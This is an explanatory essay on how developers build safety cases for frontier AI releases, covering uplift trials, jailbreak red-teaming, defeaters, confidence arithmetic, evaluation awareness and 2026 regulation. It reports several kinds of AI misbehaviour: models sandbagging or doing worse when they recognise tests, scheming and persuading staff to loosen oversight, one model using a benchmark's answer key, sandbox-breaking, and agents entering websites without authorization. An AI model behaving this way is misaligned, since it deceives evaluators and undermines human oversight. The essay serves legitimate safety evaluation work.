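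In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, checked how much those mistakes mattered. They re-examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before starting laboratory work. The original analysis implied that 56 people with models had chosen correctly but only 12 of them then succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 21%.

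According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held these people back. A developer therefore shouldn't apply the 2025 success rates to a current model without retesting. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection.

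The trial also only partly fits the uplift model. Hong and colleagues recorded when each participant succeeded, which gives the kind of success-over-time curve the model needs. But the curve stops after eight weeks, and in the invented example all the remaining uplift came from people who persisted for a year. The trial also provided the laboratory and materials and let participants do the steps separately, so its success rates may be too high for someone organising a whole project alone.

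### Testing after release

An estimate made before release can quickly become too low, because many more people start looking for jailbreaks once a model is public. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer commit to three policies. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. It then keeps the red team working, with the same access to published and black-market jailbreaks that a novice would have. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarizes the method, adds that a jailbreak bounty could also provide the ongoing estimates.

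The one-month deadline is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate many attempts that start at different times, then suppose that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to use the model's help. A developer that takes a month to react would have about two months to notice the jailbreak. If attackers kept the jailbreak secret for longer than that, the risk could pass the threshold even if the developer met its deadline.

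The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack, which may be wrong if it is widely publicized. The approach also depends on the harm being slow. If someone could do serious damage within days using a handful of answers, a month would be much too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. A deadline also wouldn't help with an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it.

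Uplift trials are too slow to repeat for every model. Righetti writes that four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers rely on between trials. This could leave a model with inadequate safeguards on the market for months, which he thinks may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. Trials can cost less than benchmarks. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while METR gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials.

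### Are the inputs only guesses?

Clymer and colleagues cite "expert assessment" as the evidence for the uplift model's inputs in their safety case. A critic could fairly object that the formula makes guesses look like measurements. The errors also multiply. If the number of attempts, the uplift per attempt and the damage from a success are each too low by a factor of two, the estimated risk is too low by a factor of eight. Clymer and colleagues themselves call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

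A safety case depends on guesses about attackers whether or not it puts numbers on them. For example, a developer that calls seven hours of jailbreaking "enough" is assuming something about how long attackers persist. If the developer writes that assumption down, other people can argue with it and sometimes test it.

The laboratory trial provided such a test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many of the trial's participants would complete the core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

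| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A developer would naturally have asked the virologists, but their median prediction for people with models was almost eight times too high. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are uncertain, but every group overestimated how much the models would help. Overestimating is the safer error in a safety case, but there is no reason to count on it next time, since Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

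Other guesses are much harder to check. The same forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. That doesn't show the forecasts became more accurate, and a 2028 without an outbreak would do little to show whether 0.005% or 1% was the better estimate.

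Some stated guesses are therefore much easier to check than others. Red teams can measure evasion times, and trials can measure novices' success over a few months. Nobody has a comparable way to find out how many people would spend a year on an attack, which is the input that mattered most in the invented example.

For inputs like that, a developer can at least report how uncertain the experts are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for every input, using a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. A computer can then draw values from those intervals thousands of times to produce a range for the final risk. The range will still be too narrow if the experts all make the same mistake, as the forecasters did about the trial.

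A developer can also run the calculation backwards. In the invented example, if the developer could accept an uplift of at most 0.9 points, the safeguards would be adequate as long as no more than 10% of attempts came from people who persist for a year. Experts may be able to say whether the true share is likely to be below 10% even if they can't say what it is.

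## How do several evaluations combine into one case?

A developer may have a benchmark score, a fine-tuning curve, jailbreak results and an estimate of uplift, all of which measure different things. Some may look reassuring and others alarming. To justify a release, the developer has to work out which claim each result supports, and whether those claims together would mean the model is safe enough.

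### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers often draw this reasoning as a tree, using a notation called claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). The top claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable biological risk", is usually too broad to test. The developer breaks it into narrower claims until a test result or document can directly support each claim at the bottom.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of step in such a tree. Decomposition divides a claim into parts that together amount to the whole. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can check directly with a checkable one. For example, a claim about a score on hacking puzzles might replace one about real hacking ability. Evidence incorporation connects a result to a claim at the bottom of the tree. Every step also needs a side-claim that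 explains why it is valid. When a developer substitutes a benchmark for a real ability, the side-claim is that a model that fails the benchmark would also fail at the real task.

A defeater is a specific doubt that would invalidate part of the tree if it were true. Suppose a developer claims that an unlearned model lacks hazardous knowledge, and cites a chance-level score as evidence. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example that the model gives correct hazardous answers after a little unrelated training. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that the grader counted refusals as wrong answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the score is accurate. In this case, a model that had only learned to hide its knowledge would get the same score.

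Each kind of defeater needs a different repair. Regrading the answers may deal with an undermining defeater. An undercutting defeater requires a different kind of test, because repeating the same one would leave the inference as weak as before. If a rebutting defeater holds, the developer has to change the model or give up the claim.

Barrett and colleagues use the Assurance 2.0 method, in which an unanswered doubt about a claim, called a defeater, leaves that claim and every claim above it in the argument tree unsupported. Good evidence elsewhere in the tree can't make up for this. The developer has to answer the defeater fully or show that the remaining doubt is a small risk that someone has assessed and accepted.

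### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use this notation to show how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. They don't define "unacceptable" with a number, because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably and a number would imply more rigour than the evidence allows.

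The safety case first separates known kinds of attack from new ones. For known kinds, the developer describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and starts with the easiest. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. In the main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

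| Level of the tree | Claim | What supports it | One defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate claims about known and new kinds of attack | A new kind of attack may do harm before monitoring catches it |
| Scenario | The model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Outside risk research and review | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
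| Proxy tasks | A model that fails two sets of capture-the-flag challenges would fail at the real thing | Trials with people at each skill level, and expert judgement | Evaluators may pick tasks that the model does badly on |
| Evaluation | The model scored below apprentice level, and the evaluators drew out its full ability | Test records, fine-tuning and independent review | Some attackers may have better training data than the evaluators |

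Goemans and colleagues match the amount of elicitation to the attacker's skill, so a scenario with an amateur needs less. In 2024 they thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate sandbagging. That view is harder to accept now that GPT-6 Astra has underperformed on safety research without anyone intending it to.

A model can pass every test in the template and still have a weak case if it passes narrowly. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduces the paper, advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold. Suppose apprentices score 40% on the challenges. A model that scores 5% would probably stay below them even if the evaluators had greatly underestimated it, but one that scores 37% might beat them with a slightly better prompt. Small doubts about the tasks,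 the threshold or sandbagging therefore matter much more for the second model, and its developer would also need to argue from safeguards.

The developer can't test the model against new kinds of attack because nobody knows what to test. The template relies on monitoring, a policy for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins objects that the template cites this evidence directly for the claim that the model poses no risk of new attacks, without an argument connecting the two. A reader could agree that all three arrangements exist and still not know why they would prevent serious harm.

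Barrett and colleagues' expanded version, in which all the figures are hypothetical, gives the developer one day to detect a new kind of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. It argues that if no past attack of a new kind did more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its discovery, an AI-enabled one shouldn't either. Writing the argument out lets critics challenge specific assumptions. There could be delays between the steps, AI-enabled attacks could spread faster than earlier ones, and managers under commercial pressure might not follow the emergency plan. The argument also fails completely for models with open weights.

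### The arithmetic of confidence

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each part of the claim that the whole response takes at most seven days. The claim has seven parts: the time limits for detection, revision and shutdown, a side-claim for each limit that its evidence is sound, and a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

If all seven must hold, and they are independent, the chance that the argument holds is the product of the seven probabilities. With the same probability p for each,

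p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.993.

The developer would have to be 99.3% sure of each of the seven parts to be 95% sure of the whole. If the developer were 90% sure of each part, confidence in the whole would be 48% (0.9^7), so the argument would be slightly more likely to fail than to hold. This argument is one small branch of a much larger tree.

These are probabilities that the argument holds, not that the model is safe. If the argument fails, the model may still be harmless, but the developer has lost this reason for thinking so.

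Independence is a strong assumption, because the same staff and budget may affect all three time limits. Without it, the developer can still add up the chances that each claim fails. If each of seven claims has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 70%, so the whole argument has at least a 30% chance of holding. That chance would be 90% if the claims always failed together, so coinciding failures help when every claim has to hold.

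The reverse is true when each argument would be enough on its own. A developer might argue that safeguards keep novices from getting dangerous help, and also that novices would fail even with the unrestricted model. If each argument is 80% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2^2, or 96%. If each is still 80% likely to hold but both depend on an assumption that is only 90% likely to be true, that chance falls to about 89%, and adding more arguments that need the same assumption can't raise it above 90%.

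A safety case can also go wrong by treating two arguments as each sufficient when they aren't. Google DeepMind published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that this would take both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, so a model that lacked either would be safe. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and five other reviewers disagreed, because a model without awareness of its situation might find the missing information in its prompt, and one without stealth might persuade staff to reduce their oversight. They recommended requiring DeepMind to show that the model lacked both. If each of those claims were 80% likely and they were independent, requiring both instead of either would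 lower the probability that the argument holds from 96% to 64%.

### When every test can fail together

Nearly all behavioural tests rely on the same assumption, that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If the model detects tests and behaves differently in them, then its benchmark scores, refusals and results with better prompts may all mislead in the same direction.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. The researchers did not measure whether models would suspect a test without being asked, or act on that suspicion.

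Anthropic has looked for signs that models recognize a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of a model's internal values found such signs in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims the rate in use is below 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. Repeating the test a thousand more times would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

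The number of tests in a safety case can therefore be a poor guide to its strength. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but outside reviewers found that nine checked essentially the same thing, which was whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted about three distinct tests. Even three different tests would share a weakness if the model recognised them all as tests.

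If a model has already scored at chance on one benchmark, a second chance-level score on a similar benchmark would add little to the case. A long fine-tuning attack that failed to raise the score would add much more. The developer can also use evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test, such as records of what its training data left out, or tests of the classifiers on their own. Feakins compares this to aviation, where engineers call an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in testing.

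A model's recognition that it is being tested may not affect every result equally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of this awareness across 37 open models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs of measures. A low score on one awareness test therefore can't rule out that a model recognises tests, and a sign of recognition in one evaluation doesn't show that the model recognised the others. The developer has to check for recognition in each test that the case relies on.

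### Are the numbers worth having?

The percentages in these calculations are mostly somebody's judgement, and many safety-case practitioners distrust them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such figures to look rigorous.

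The method can also penalise careful work. If a developer splits one vague claim into five precise ones, each slightly uncertain, the product goes down even though the argument is easier to check.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more reproducible. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts in different fields and estimate the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold. Seven of the eight received estimates between 62% and 73%, and these changed little when they repeated the procedure ten times. But all 50 "experts" were the same model and probably made many of the same mistakes, so the estimates may be inaccurate even though they are consistent.

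Critics of the numbers argue that the real gain comes from looking for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving that job to people who want to find them. The developer's team makes the strongest argument it can, and challengers try to break it, first from inside the company and then from outside. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the finding to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

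The DeepMind review supports this view. Six part-time reviewers spent about four person-months on it and produced a long list of defeaters, some of which DeepMind hadn't identified. Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence with probability theory, and found the process valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The team published no numerical estimates because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, it concluded qualitatively that DeepMind's results moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks tested and weakly supported the broader claims about what the model could do in use.

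Looking for weaknesses can also improve the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a role-played trial in which a fictional robotics company had to decide whether to use an AI coding agent. Checking whether the company understood its own justification led the participants to change the system and the decision, as well as the document.

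The critics are mostly right, but multiplying probabilities can show something a list of defeaters doesn't: seven claims that each seem very likely may have no more than an even chance of all being true. The calculation is useful for finding out how sure a developer would need to be of each claim, and for comparing two versions of an argument. Assurance 2.0 recommends it mainly for such comparisons. A developer shouldn't publish the result as if it were a measured level of confidence.

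The search for defeaters can also become a formality. A developer can list twenty doubts, dismiss them all, and produce an impressive document without learning anything. Feakins calls the general problem "paper safety". *Defeater Cards* recommends recording how serious each doubt would be if it were true and why it was dismissed, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

### When results conflict

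Suppose nine methods of drawing out an ability fail and a tenth succeeds. If the success can be reproduced, it disproves the claim that the model lacks the ability. The nine failures show only that those methods didn't work, so it would be a mistake to average the ten results or go with the majority.

This also follows from how test recognition affects different claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a claim that a model can do something still holds if the model behaves differently in tests, because it did the thing at least under test conditions. A claim that some behaviour stays below a threshold, however, may be false in use. Doubts about the tests therefore weaken the evidence from the nine failures much more than the evidence from the success.

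Before counting an unusual result as a success, evaluators should repeat it with fresh questions, because it could be luck. They should also check that the ability came from the model rather than from information in the prompt or the fine-tuning data. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Correct answers obtained that way are weak evidence of the research ability that the benchmark was meant to measure.

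To defeat the claim, a successful attack must also fall within the claim's conditions. If a developer claims only that people with $30,000 can't get dangerous help from a model, an attack that costs $2 million doesn't defeat that claim. This limit is fair only if the developer wrote it down beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could change the limit after every successful attack to exclude it.

The rule is stricter for claims that a model cannot do something than for claims about how much effort it takes or how often it happens. For claims about effort or frequency, a success is one more observation to include in the estimate.

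When new evidence defeats a claim in the safety case, the developer can change the model or narrow the claim, for instance from "the model can't do this" to "people using the API can't get the model to do this". The narrower claim needs its own evidence, because the tests that failed to find the ability were meant to show what the model could do, and they may be weak evidence about what an attacker could get through an API.

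### A full case for an imaginary model

In an example with invented figures, a model scores 70% on a four-option biology hazard benchmark before unlearning and 26% afterwards. If we allow for guessing, it could answer about 60% of the questions before unlearning and about 1% afterwards. The developer drafts an inability argument, claiming that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because it no longer has the knowledge.

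A reviewer raises two defeaters. The first is that the grader may have counted refusals or badly formatted replies as wrong, so the developer counts these separately and grades written answers as well as multiple-choice letters. The score stays at about 26%, which resolves this defeater. The second is that a model with hidden knowledge would get the same score, so the developer runs a fine-tuning attack.

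After eight training steps on encyclopaedia text that contains no hazardous biology, the model scores 68%. A similar model that never learned the material scores 27% after the same training. The attack has restored 42 of the 44 points that unlearning removed, and the text can't have taught the model those answers. The developer repeats the attack with a new random seed and gets nearly the same result.

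This defeats the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge. The developer can no longer use unlearning to support an inability argument, and has to assume that the model contains at least the knowledge it needed to score 70%. That score doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, because it may not translate into success in a laboratory. The developer could still try to argue that even the restored model is too weak to be dangerous.

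Meanwhile, a red team attacks the API for 600 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. This is compatible with the fine-tuning result, which showed that the knowledge is in the weights. The red team's failure is evidence that the knowledge is hard to extract through the API. The developer therefore drops the inability argument and writes a safeguard argument. Its top claim is that offering the model through the API for the next twelve months, with the listed safeguards, will keep the added risk of a biological attack by novices below an agreed limit.

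| Claim | Evidence | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified the main ways a novice could use the model to cause harm | Review by outside biosecurity experts | The experts may have missed a route |
| 2. Finding a universal jailbreak takes skilled people at least 200 hours on average | None found in 600 hours, though the same team broke an older system in 20 | An automated attack may be much faster |
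| 3. With that much delay, the added risk stays below the limit | An uplift model that assumes the knowledge is intact | The number of very persistent attackers is a guess |
| 4. The safeguards stay this strong for a year | Retests, a bug bounty, account bans and frequent updates | Someone may keep a jailbreak secret |
| 5. Nobody steals and spreads the weights | An outside security audit | A state may succeed where the auditors failed |

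The 200 hours in claim 2 come from the rule of three. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, 600 hours without finding any are compatible with an average of 200 hours per jailbreak, but not with a much shorter average. The older system served as a positive control.

The argument also needs a side-claim that the risk stays below the limit if all five claims are true. If the developer is 95% sure of each of these six claims, and they are independent, the whole argument has a 74% chance of holding. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.1% sure of each claim. Claim 3 is unlikely to get close to that, so working on it would help more than another few hundred hours of jailbreaking.

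Claim 2 would be weakened most if the model recognised tests, because it might refuse a red team's requests more firmly than a real attacker's. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the classifiers around a helpful-only version of the model. If the classifiers still stop the attacks, the claim no longer depends on how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

A separate argument could help more. Suppose a trial found that novices gained almost nothing from the unrestricted model, with its knowledge intact. The added risk might then stay below the limit even if every safeguard failed. If this second argument were 70% likely to hold, and independent of the first, the chance that at least one of them holds would be 92%, up from 74% for the first alone. The actual gain would be smaller, because both arguments depend on claim 1.

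The unlearning may still be worth keeping as an extra safeguard, because the model might answer badly even when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers. But the developer should count this benefit only after measuring it, by turning the classifiers off and trying the same jailbreaks on the model with and without unlearning.

The claims that survive depend on what the developer wants to release.

| Access | Probes needed | Claim that survives these results |
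|---|---|---|
| API | Jailbreak tests of the whole system, including automated attacks and account bans; an uplift estimate that assumes the knowledge is intact | Novices can't get enough help within the stated effort, as long as the safeguards are running and the other claims hold |
| Fine-tuning service | The same tests on customers' copies, after training on harmful and on harmless data; tests of how well the service screens customers | None yet; a safeguard claim limited to screened customers could survive if the classifiers hold on their copies |
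| Open weights | Malicious fine-tuning in biology; comparison with experts and a fixed danger threshold; an uplift trial with the strongest version | None that relies on unlearning or jailbreak tests; an inability claim could survive only if the strongest version stays well below the threshold |

A customer of the fine-tuning service could restore the unlearned knowledge by accident, because training on harmless text was enough to do it. A filter that looks for hazardous biology in the training data would find nothing to block. The developer also can't use the red team's 600 hours of testing as evidence for this service, because a customer's copy may have lost both the unlearning and the refusals that backed up the classifiers. The classifiers would then have to stop nearly everything by themselves, and the developer needs to test whether they can.

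With open weights, anyone can repeat the eight training steps, so nobody needs a jailbreak. Any case for release would have to rest on malicious fine-tuning tests. Neither the unlearning nor the 26% score would support that case. If the strongest fine-tuned version came close to the threshold, the developer would have no case for releasing the weights, however well the API had resisted attack.

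## What do developers and regulators now ask for and publish?

The developer in that example could set its own danger threshold and choose what to publish. Real developers still decide much of this themselves, but the largest have promised to follow published frameworks, and California and the EU have begun to ask for evidence.

### What the company frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous ability and tie safeguards to them. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even for use inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without human direction.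 When OpenAI judged that Astra might reach this level, it tightened security around saved copies of the model and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

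Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "safety case". Under the September 2025 edition, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The company couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model, had reached several of these thresholds, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A developer that can't rule out a threshold should apply its safeguards, because a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

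A release under these frameworks usually needs both kinds of argument. The developer argues from safeguards for a threshold the model has passed, and from lack of capability for the next one up. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology, so it relies on safeguards against novices, but it also has to claim that the model is below Critical. Low scores therefore still matter for the most capable models, but now as evidence that a model can't replace an expert, which is harder to test than whether it can help a beginner.

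### What the law and official guidance ask for

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, has its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations. They have to publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, judge whether safeguards are adequate and use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

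SB 53 mainly holds developers to the frameworks they write, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't prescribe an elicitation method or a jailbreak test, so a developer with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one with a precise framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. The code's chapter on safety and security asks for elicitation that minimizes the risk of missing an ability, accounts for possible sandbagging, and matches what realistic attackers could do. Signatories also have to test whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people can get round them.

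The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to accept the remaining risk. The report must describe the safety margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A report that meets these requirements is close to a safety case with a stated scope.

In January 2025, the US standards agency NIST published voluntary draft guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. They advise developers to estimate what malicious users could get from a model, test whether those users could bypass the safeguards, and manage the risk before release.

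None of these texts sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster for a release. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it leaves the acceptable probability to the developer. A company can therefore follow all three texts and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

### Three releases from autumn 2026

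The table compares the main findings for the three companies' newest large models. These findings come mostly from Mowshowitz's readings of the release documents and from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement | CB-2 not reached | Several thresholds not ruled out |
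| Safeguards | OpenAI changed what the model refuses after its resistance to jailbreaks fell | Described as being as robust as Fable 5.1's, with about 55% fewer blocked requests | Red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" |
| Outside testers | AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur Research, among others | AISI, METR and Frontier Design | Independent testers, including for weapons risks |
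| Signs that the model recognises tests | More than GPT-6 Astra | More than any other recent Claude model | Much higher than before |

The full documents are long, and Google's safety report alone has 217 pages. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and deliberate underperformance. To decide whether to trust a low result, a reader would have to check the full documents to see whether the evaluators used a helpful-only model, how long they worked, and whether they tried a fine-tuning attack.

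All three of the newest models show more signs of recognising tests. This weakens the inability arguments most, and it may also explain a disagreement about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's High-level biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found mixed results, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and did worse on them, deliberately or not.

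The disagreement could also have an ordinary cause, such as different prompts, tools or questions. Either way, if Sequitur's improvements are reproducible, they should outweigh a flat score on another test.

Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 came partly from exercises in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for teams that used Claude Opus 5.5. In the two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

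The feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. But the teams also had serious problems with the product and its tools, which Anthropic says weren't necessarily due to the model's ability. An attacker with better software might not have those problems, so Anthropic should fix them and repeat the exercise before treating the low scores as a limit on what the model can do. Mowshowitz also objects that it is unclear how high a score would have crossed the threshold. If the developer decides that only after seeing the results, it could set the threshold just above even an alarming score.

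### What the safeguard results leave open

Anthropic's claim about Fable 5.2's safeguards needs more evidence than the number of blocks. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 and biology blocks by about 40%. Nearly all blocked requests are probably legitimate, so this is good for users, but it is almost no evidence of how well the safeguards stop attackers. Attackers are so rare that the total would have fallen by about the same amount whether the new classifiers stopped all of them or none. Only a new round of jailbreak tests could show that the safeguards are as robust as before.

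Anthropic's earlier results also use different standards. It reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that there was no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak can be universal without being severe, so readers can't tell from the second statement whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI describes its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra in more detail. It attacked the model without the finished product's classifiers and other safeguards, so the results measure only the model's own resistance. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier OpenAI models. Those models therefore did badly on it, which makes Astra's improvement look larger than it would on prompts chosen without regard to any model. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used in training,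 to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks.

In the other test, attackers could adapt over several turns and try repeatedly. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. This standard is much harder to meet than one based on an average. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would have a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99^100). The standard is also closer to what matters for a safety case, because a determined attacker won't stop after one refusal.

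### Missing counts

Kaur's preliminary review covered nine public documents from 2023 to May 2025, including ones on GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. In them, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were. The review doesn't cover any 2026 releases, so it can't show whether reporting has since improved.

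Some signs suggest that it has. Anthropic reports counts with clear denominators for its research exercises, although they record what participants thought rather than what the model did. The card for GPT-6 Astra gives 95% confidence intervals for its refusal rates on the fixed jailbreak prompts. Readers can use a rate and its interval to estimate how many independent trials the developer assumed.

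A result of zero needs the same treatment. In Singh's October 2026 paper, a banking agent that was not under attack committed no security violations in 20 trials. Singh set the reference rate for normal behavior at 16.8%, the upper confidence limit for 0 out of 20, rather than at zero. A developer that reported only "no violations" would hide the fact that 20 trials can't rule out a rate well above zero.

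Release documents also compare new models with old ones, which takes more data than estimating an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the probability is about 23%. Small increases in harm are hard to detect for the same reason. OpenAI's card says that Astra's decline on one set of hateful image requests isn't statistically significant. Readers can't tell whether that is reassuring without knowing how large a decline the test could have detected.

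Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each category of harm, including the unit of each trial, the counts, the results on a positive control and the strongest claim the evidence supports. Developers would also have to commit to their categories and decision rules before testing. This would prevent a problem that Mowshowitz found in Google's report on Argon, where Google compared the model with different predecessors on different measures so that it always looked better.

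Kaur says that laboratories already have all the information needed to fill in the form. That seems too optimistic for at least one entry, the rate at which an attack succeeds against acceptable models, which Kaur elsewhere calls hard to estimate. But developers certainly know how many prompts they used and how many succeeded.

### Reasons for withholding detail

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The EU code similarly lets them publish a summary that leaves out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

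OpenAI also cited an unfinished investigation when it delayed giving Australian government agencies a detailed account of how agents built on its models had accessed their websites without authorization. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

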